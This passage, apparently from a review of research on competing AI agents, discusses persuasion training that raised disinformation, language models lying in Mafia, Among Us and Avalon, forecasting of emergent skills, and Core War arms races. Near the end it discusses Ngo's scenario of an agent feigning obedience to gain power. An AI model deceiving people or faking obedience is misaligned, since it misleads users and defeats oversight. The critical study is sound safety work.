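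Some of the paper's headline figures also combine results from different models. For example, it reports a 4.9-point gain in votes alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain in votes was for Llama. The rise in disinformation was for Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that version of the training.

The pattern partly held with a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

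Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). GPT-4o flagged false claims in fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches, so false claims can explain very little of this gain. The model must have become more persuasive mostly in other ways, and the extra false claims look more like a side effect than a cause.

In the experiment, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone, and one post gave a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78. Such false claims carried unusually little risk because the simulated people chose by comparing the messages and never learned to distrust them. In Kuhn poker, by contrast, an opponent who meets too many bluffs starts to call, which limits the gains from bluffing. El and Zou suggest that real users may penalise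 fabricated claims because they have other sources of information.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from competition. During training, each message competed only with another message from the same model, and no rival adapted to the model. Training on messages that a single reader rated highly might have had the same effect. A useful comparison would be to train one model this way and another against a rival that is also learning.

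GPT-4o's judgments add further uncertainty. People checked 20 of them for each kind of behaviour and mostly agreed, but 20 is a small sample for such rare events. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages, it would flag about 10 in every 1,000, compared with the 17 it flagged in Qwen's original posts. A constant error rate would not create an increase after training, but the rate might rise if training made the messages more enthusiastic and GPT-4o wrongly flagged enthusiasm as exaggeration.

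### Games that give someone a reason to lie

In social deduction games, a few players have secret roles and can win only by misleading the others. Researchers often use these games to study deception by language models. The experiments below test how well existing models deceive when a game requires it, but none of them trained a model by having it compete.

In Mafia, secret killers hide among bystanders, who try to vote them out. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4o play 35 games with two killers and eight bystanders. They then asked another model, GPT-4-Turbo, to identify the killers from transcripts of these games and of 28 games between people. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo named at least one killer correctly.

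| Transcript up to | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% |

Overall, GPT-4-Turbo succeeded with 52% of the transcripts from models (58 of 111) and 59% of those from people (51 of 87). Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in this game, but the evidence is weak. The difference could be due to chance even if every transcript came from a separate game, and the same games actually appear several times, cut off at different days. The result for day 4 is the reverse, although only 17 games lasted that long.

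The two sets of games also differed greatly in length. The models sent an average of 269 messages per game with 110 words in each, while the people, whom the original researchers had recruited online, sent 73 messages of 6 words, so the totals were roughly 30,000 words and 430. Kao and colleagues reply that long transcripts did not hurt GPT-4-Turbo's performance, because it did better when it was given more days of play. But later days also contain more votes and deaths, and this useful evidence could outweigh any confusion from the length. A fairer comparison would limit models and people to the same number of words.

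Among Us is similar, except that the innocent players, called crewmates, can also win by completing tasks. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) ran 1,100 text-only games with Llama 3.2. A Gemini model classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or evasive language, and 2.2% as outright falsehoods. No type of deception reliably predicted who would win.

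Milkowski and Weninger found that equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, and interpret this as a response to suspicion. A simpler explanation is that players speak and vote at meetings, so games with more ejections usually have more meetings and therefore more statements of every kind. Equivocation was also the most common type among crewmates, who had no secret role to hide, so Llama 3.2 may talk vaguely whatever its role.

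Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us in Minecraft, where players can deceive through actions as well as words. They identified 23 kinds of deception, including pretending to do a task, running away after a killing and inventing an alibi. Some of the most successful models relied mainly on behaving like ordinary crewmates, while others told many specific lies.

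The software around the model also affected how often the impostors won and how they deceived. Ahn and colleagues showed this by keeping the model the same and changing its memory, planning and instructions. A rate measured in one set-up is therefore not a fixed property of the model. One set of instructions contained only the rules and the player's role, while another also explained deceptive tactics with worked examples, and deception that follows such examples is not emergent.

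Models may deceive more patiently when given more time to think. In Avalon, another game with secret roles, evil players can sabotage missions or let them succeed to gain trust. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) found that evil players using GPT-5.1 let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. This evidence is only suggestive, because 12 games is a small sample and the strategy was slightly more common at medium effort than at high.

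The main objection to all these games is that the models are playing a role. The prompt includes instructions for how an impostor can win, and a model that lies in response is following them. The same model may not lie to users, so its lies in a game are not enough to infer a general tendency to deceive. But the games can still measure how well a model can deceive, and someone could instruct the same model to deceive people outside a game who do not expect it.

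Gemini seems to label another model's statements in Among Us about as well as a person does. In a check of 50 statements, its labels matched people's 86% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 73% of the time. But agreement on a label does not show that the speaker was lying. If an impostor played by Llama 3.2 says it was in a room it wasn't in, the game's records can show that the statement is false, but the model may have lost track of where it was. Kao and colleagues avoid this problem by counting everything a killer says as a lie, although killers also say many true things.

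## Can new skills be predicted before they appear?

Before box surfing appeared, the designers of hide-and-seek suspected that the agents had finished learning, and they had not realised that surfing was possible. Predicting how a competing agent will develop involves predicting whether it will acquire another skill, when, which skill, and what goals it will pursue outside the contest. Researchers can forecast a player's overall strength fairly well, and can sometimes predict when a skill they already know to look for will appear. They are much worse at predicting which new skill will appear, and there is very little evidence about goals.

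### Playing strength follows a smooth curve

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and compared the networks' Elo ratings with their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training took.

On every board, as compute increased, the best rating stayed near the level of random play, then climbed steadily, and levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, ten times as much compute added about 500 Elo points. Each step up in board size required 4 times as much compute to improve on random play and 7 times as much to reach perfect play. Jones could therefore use small boards to predict results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as he included more small boards.

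Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to get five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. If two players trained with compute C₁ and C₂, and each had a network of the best size for its compute, the first player's expected score is

E₁ = 1/(1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The exponent α was 0.55 in both games. Neumann and Gros calculate that it would be about 1.3 for Jones's results in Hex, and they do not know why the two differ.

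| First player's advantage in compute | Expected score in Connect Four or Pentago | Expected score in Hex |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 59% | 71% |
| 10 times | 78% | 95% |
| 100 times | 93% | 99.7% |

Jones rounds the win rate of an agent with twice its opponent's compute to two-thirds, and notes that a simple model gives the same number. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute then wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps agents accumulate strategies in proportion to their compute, and the one with the better strategy wins. Jones says the match may be a coincidence. But if the model is roughly right, it shows how strength could be predictable even when the winning strategy is not, because it gives each player's chance of winning without specifying what the highest number will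 be.

Before the experiment, Jones wondered whether ratings would jump when an agent reached a key insight. He found no jumps, though he notes that this could be specific to Hex. Many small, sudden discoveries could also produce a smooth curve, because a rating averages over everything a player does.

A rating curve partly indicates whether a player will keep learning. If the player's rating is still climbing and perfect play is far off, it probably has more to learn, but it may improve by executing familiar strategies more accurately rather than finding new ones. In small games of Hex, researchers can measure the remaining room for improvement by comparing the player with a perfect program, but no such program exists for hide-and-seek.

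Extrapolating from smaller networks can also give the wrong prediction for larger ones. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in Oware and Checkers, ratings rose steadily with network size and then began to fall. The Oware players had not reached the limit of the game, since others trained with different settings scored higher.

Forecasts for agents without opponents can sometimes reach well beyond the training runs they are based on. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) gave such agents Elo ratings by comparing which of two agents scored higher on the same level. They used training runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations to predict ratings at 10¹⁹. In Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, they predicted a rating of 2,267, and the result was 2,186. An agent at the predicted rating would have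 beaten the real one about 61% of the time, a modest error for a hundredfold extrapolation. Average score, the more usual measure, was much harder to extrapolate.

Zheng and colleagues also looked at which achievements the Craftax agents unlocked. Agents first improved by fighting better. Between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, they learned to enter a dungeon and largely stopped fighting, although fighting still earned reward. During this switch, a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one. The researchers fitted their rating curve only to larger training runs, so the curve does not cover the switch. Even if it did, a single rating could not have shown that one skill was replacing another.

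### Are sudden skills an artefact of measurement?

If strength grows smoothly, skills may seem to appear suddenly only because researchers measure them badly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) make this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer has five tokens (small pieces of text, such as digits), and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵, while the average number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − p).

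| Chance that each token is right | Answers entirely right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

As the chance of getting each part of an answer right rises in even steps from 50% to 90%, the average number of errors falls evenly, but the share of perfect answers rises more and more steeply. A small test makes this rise look even more sudden, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

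Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic by models in the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the apparent jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. The team also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable pass mark.

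Some abilities do seem to appear abruptly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of exam questions during training. Performance still jumped when the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, a continuous quantity. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, that stay discontinuous under other measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

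A measure with a ceiling can also hide continued progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that success rates flatten as they approach 100%, even if the error rate keeps falling by the same factor. For example, a rise from 98% to 99% is only one percentage point, but it halves the number of failures.

The argument about measurement explains only part of what happened in hide-and-seek. To get over a wall, a seeker has to reach a ramp, grab it, drag it, let go and climb. If each step succeeds with probability p, all five succeed with probability p⁵, as with the five-token answer. But in a contest, the threshold for success is part of the game. A seeker gets no reward for dragging a ramp halfway, and the hiders have little reason to lock the ramps until seekers start getting in. The jump in success therefore changes what both teams learn next, even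 if the individual steps improved gradually. The researchers also tracked the stages with continuous measures, such as how far the ramps moved, although people decided where one stage ended and the next began.

### Timing a skill that researchers can name

The earlier invented example of a seeker learning to use a ramp shows how a better measure might help predict when a skill will appear. The probability of using the ramp rises sharply after about 1,000 units of time, and a pass-or-fail score did not cause this rise, because probability is continuous. But the average number of games per use follows almost a straight line.

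| Time | Games in which the seeker uses the ramp | Average number of games per use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 501 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 905 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10 |

When the probability x of ramp use is small, it grows at a rate of about x², so 1/x falls by about 1 per unit of time. Someone who measured x at times 0 and 501 could extend the line of 1/x to zero and predict a takeoff at around time 1,000.

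This forecast needs a lot of data. A sample of 1,000 games would contain about one use of the ramp at the start and two at time 501, too few to fit a line. Even with 100,000 games at each point, the predicted time would have a standard error of about 12%. The forecast also requires someone to know that ramp use is worth counting, and there is no trend to extrapolate until the hiders' forts have made the ramp useful.

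Changes inside the network may give earlier warning than behaviour does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied how small language models learn induction, the simple ability to continue a sequence correctly when it starts again. Before this ability appears, a component of the network learns to attend to the previous token. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting points and recorded when this precursor passed a fixed threshold.

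The precursor appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training run. It also predicted almost perfectly which models would acquire the ability first. Howe used 15 models to set the width of a forecast window at 300 steps, and the ability then appeared within the window for all the other 15. The same rule correctly forecast the time for all 10 models with a wider network and 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language. A rule based on training loss predicted the order in which the 30 models acquired the ability equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps' warning.

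The number of training steps between the precursor and the ability varied more than twofold with the training settings. The ratio between the two steps was steadier, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor did. If the precursor appeared at step 5,000, the ability would therefore be expected at about step 5,950.

Howe also tested for false alarms, using an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without induction. Howe trained 10 models that could not acquire induction, and the precursor appeared in all 10. Requiring an early behavioural sign as well as the precursor removed the false alarms.

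The same problem would probably arise in hide-and-seek. A seeker has to be able to climb ramps and grab boxes before it can surf, but seekers could do both long before they surfed because those skills had other uses. A warning based on them would have come hundreds of millions of episodes too early. Howe's method also requires already knowing what the ability is and how the network produces it. The method has worked in small models without opponents, which is promising but still far from predicting a tactic that nobody has imagined.

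### Which skill comes next?

How often a situation arises is a rough guide to when agents learn to handle it. In their later work, Neumann and Gros found that the n-th most common position in AlphaZero's games has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n^α, where α is between 0.8 and 1. If α is 1, the hundredth most common position is a hundred times rarer than the most common. Networks evaluated the common positions most accurately, even though these come early in the game and are much harder for an ordinary search program to solve.

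The finding suggests that agents will learn to handle common situations first and may stay weak in rare ones for a long time, as KataGo did with ring-shaped groups. But the finding concerns positions rather than skills, and frequencies change as the players improve. It also has exceptions, such as Oware, where many endings look alike and late positions are therefore unusually common. The largest networks got better at these easy positions but forgot some of what they had learned about openings, which probably explains why their ratings fell.

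*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of whether competition leads to predictable strategies, because it repeated the same arms race 96 times. The game was Core War, in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer with a shared, circular memory of 8,000 cells. Each warrior tries to crash the others by getting them to execute an invalid instruction. Memory holds both instructions and data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent or itself. People have played Core War since 1984 and developed standard tactics, such as scattering invalid instructions ("bombing"), self-copying, and scanning for the enemy.

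A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. At each moment of a battle, the surviving warriors shared a fixed number of points. In a duel where one warrior crashes halfway through, for example, the survivor ends with 1.5 points and the loser with 0.5. This scoring rewarded warriors for surviving and eliminating rivals without specifying a tactic. The search sorted warriors by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best warrior of each kind. This preserved odd designs that might lead to something better. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best warrior overall, the search did worse.

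They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written programs.

| Warriors | Human programs beaten | Human programs beaten or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One written by the model without evolution, on average | 1.7% | – |
| Best of eight written without evolution | 22.1% | – |
| All the evolved warriors together | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| One evolved warrior, on average | – | 27.9% |

The 96.3% figure means that almost every human program had at least one evolved warrior that could beat or tie it. Because a warrior was evolved specifically to beat each program, this is less impressive than it sounds. The 27.9% figure shows how narrow these specialists were. A forecaster could have predicted that evolution would produce a warrior able to beat or tie nearly any given opponent, but not that the same warrior would do well against others.

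Kumar and colleagues then ran the arms race itself 96 times, starting each run from a different human-written program. In each round, the model evolved a warrior to beat the earlier ones. The researchers tested the winners against 317 human-written programs not used in training. On average, warriors from later rounds beat or tied more of these programs, and one of the best beat or tied 84.5% of them. Training against up to ten previous winners instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

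The separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues compare to mammals and insects evolving eyes independently. They measured a warrior's behaviour as its list of scores against the 317 human programs. These lists differed less between runs in later rounds, but the code did not become more similar. The effect was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. Complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds, according to their fitted curve. Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run as it went on, partly because the method makes each new opponent a smaller share of a growing field.

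This is evidence that some results of an arms race are repeatable. Someone who had seen the first 50 runs could reasonably predict that the next one would produce increasingly versatile warriors with a somewhat familiar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They could not predict the code, and they might not be able to predict the tactics either, because two warriors can have the same list of scores and win in different ways. Some warriors also exploited edge cases in the existing simulator, for instance by making numbers grow extremely large, so Kumar and colleagues modified it.

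Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a warrior's versatility can be predicted from its code. They converted each program into a list of numbers with a standard text-processing model, then fitted a linear formula to predict the share of human-written programs it would beat or tie. On warriors left out of the fitting, the formula had an R² of 0.461, so its typical error was about 27% smaller than that of always guessing the average. This is a good result for such a simple method, since a small change in the code can reverse a battle. Measuring versatility directly takes 317 simulated match-ups, so the formula could help researchers discard weak programs with less computation.

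But the formula evaluates a warrior that already exists, whereas forecasting would mean predicting what the next round will produce. A useful test would be to fit the formula only to early rounds, predict which kinds of warrior will win later, and compare the predictions with the results.

### Goals that outlast the contest

Richard Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) considers how general artificial intelligence might arise from competition in a rich simulated world. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions to get more of it. Ngo predicts that the reward will not directly encourage the agents' most interesting and intelligent behaviour. Researchers would care far more about these abilities than about the food, but the abilities are much harder to recognise and reward.

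Ngo compares this to human evolution. Evolution did not select people for running companies or writing software, yet people learn these jobs in a few years because they start with general abilities such as abstraction and memory. They also start with motives that a few years of training seldom remove. An agent might likewise acquire a motive such as accumulating resources during a long period of competition, because having more resources helped in nearly every situation.

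Suppose developers then briefly train the agent to run a company and penalise it for hoarding. The agent could lose its motive to accumulate resources, or it could keep the motive and work out that the best way to accumulate them is to appear obedient until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while losing the motive means removing a goal that training had reinforced for a very long time.

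As in the ramp example, a behaviour becomes more common in proportion to D, the reward it adds. If an obedient agent and one that only pretends to obey act identically during the final training, neither earns more reward, so D is zero and that training doesn't directly favour either. The outcome then depends largely on what the agent was like beforehand. The argument therefore requires an agent that can pretend well. If the agent sometimes hoards during training, D is no longer zero, and the penalty can work against the motive. It is also unclear whether training favours whichever change takes fewer inferences, which Ngo offers as a plausible comparison, not a proof.

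As a remedy, Ngo suggests teaching obedience during the long competitive phase. People would give the agents instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for following them. The instructions would often go against the agents' existing motives, so that following them would be the only behaviour that consistently paid. Several replies to the post question whether this would work:

- **Literal obedience:** agents rewarded for jumping when told to, as measured by their time off the ground, might jump off cliffs or climb trees.
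- **Obedience from fear:** agents might obey only because disobedience gets them killed in the simulation, and stop when that threat disappears.
- **False commands:** if agents obey a voice from the sky, a rival can climb a tree and shout "bring food". Agents would then learn to distrust any instruction that does not have exactly the usual form.
- **Obedience as a means:** agents that already care about survival and resources might follow instructions to get them, just as the company manager does.

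Ngo accepts that the last objection is a real concern, but he hopes timing will make a difference, since instructions that begin 20% of the way through training have much longer to shape an agent's motives than a task added at 99%. He also defines obedience as following the spirit of an instruction, which partly answers the first objection, though someone would still have to find a way to reward that kind of obedience.

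Experiments with competing agents support the first half of Ngo's argument. Agents learned to build forts, feint and bluff without being directly rewarded for any of these. The evidence that motives persist is much weaker. The Craftax agents largely stopped fighting when they found a behaviour that brought more reward, so a well-rewarded behaviour can disappear quickly. But fighting was useful only in some situations, and Ngo's claim is about motives that help in almost all of them. An agent can also drop a behaviour and keep the motive behind it, as a person who wants more money might change jobs to earn it. Current language models are an imperfect test too, because they learn from human writing before they compete and could pick up motives from it.

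To test whether motives that are useful throughout training are harder to remove, researchers could train two groups of agents in many different contests. Hoarding resources would help the first group in every contest and the second in only half of them. Both groups would then train on a new task that penalized hoarding, until they stopped hoarding. Finally, the researchers would remove the penalty, clearly signal this to the agents, and see which group started hoarding again. If the first group did so much more often, that would be good evidence that consistently useful motives are harder to remove.

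### What developers can do

Developers can record many kinds of behaviour from the start of training, including behaviour with no obvious purpose. In hide-and-seek, they might log every combination of objects that an agent touches, grabs or stands on. Separate counts of each behaviour are more informative than an average score, as the switch from fighting to exploring in Craftax shows. Detecting rare behaviour requires many games. A behaviour that never appears in 10,000 games could still occur in up to about 0.03% of games, at 95% confidence.

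When a count jumps, developers can check whether the jump is real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, comparing tasks of similar difficulty, and looking for changes inside the network that precede the jump. It also helps to write down forecasts before training and to include runs in which the skill cannot appear, as Howe did, because a warning sign that shows up in every run cannot be used to predict the skill.

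It may also be possible to detect new skills without specifying them in advance. In the experiments that used a teacher to arrange hide-and-seek games, the researchers suggested that a new skill quickly changes the value of almost every situation. A sudden rise in the error of the agents' value estimates could therefore signal that one side has discovered something. This would not identify the skill, but people would know when to watch the games. The error might also rise for other reasons, so this method would need the same tests for false alarms.

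Tests on tasks outside the training contest show how broadly a skill applies. In Core War, testing the evolved warriors against human programs showed that some that had looked successful against their own targets were specialists. Such tests are especially useful when the judges learn along with the agents. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, an evolving reviewer graded the work of programs that write software, so a rising grade could mean better software or a more lenient reviewer. The programs passed 82.1% of separate test tasks, compared with 75.0% for a version with a fixed evaluator, which is evidence of real improvement. Such tests remain reliable only if developers keep the tasks out of training and avoid using them repeatedly to choose between agents, which would gradually fit the agents to the test.

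Developers can also train adversaries to find an agent's flaws before anyone else does. Such adversaries exposed weaknesses in KataGo that years of ordinary play had missed. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary of the Core War work, suggests that similar arms races could automate part of this search. A single adversary may keep finding variations of one attack, so it makes sense to train several from different starting points and to repeat the search after every repair. If the adversaries find nothing, developers should report how much computing power and access to the agent the adversaries had, because a brief search from outside is much weaker evidence of safety than a long one with full access.
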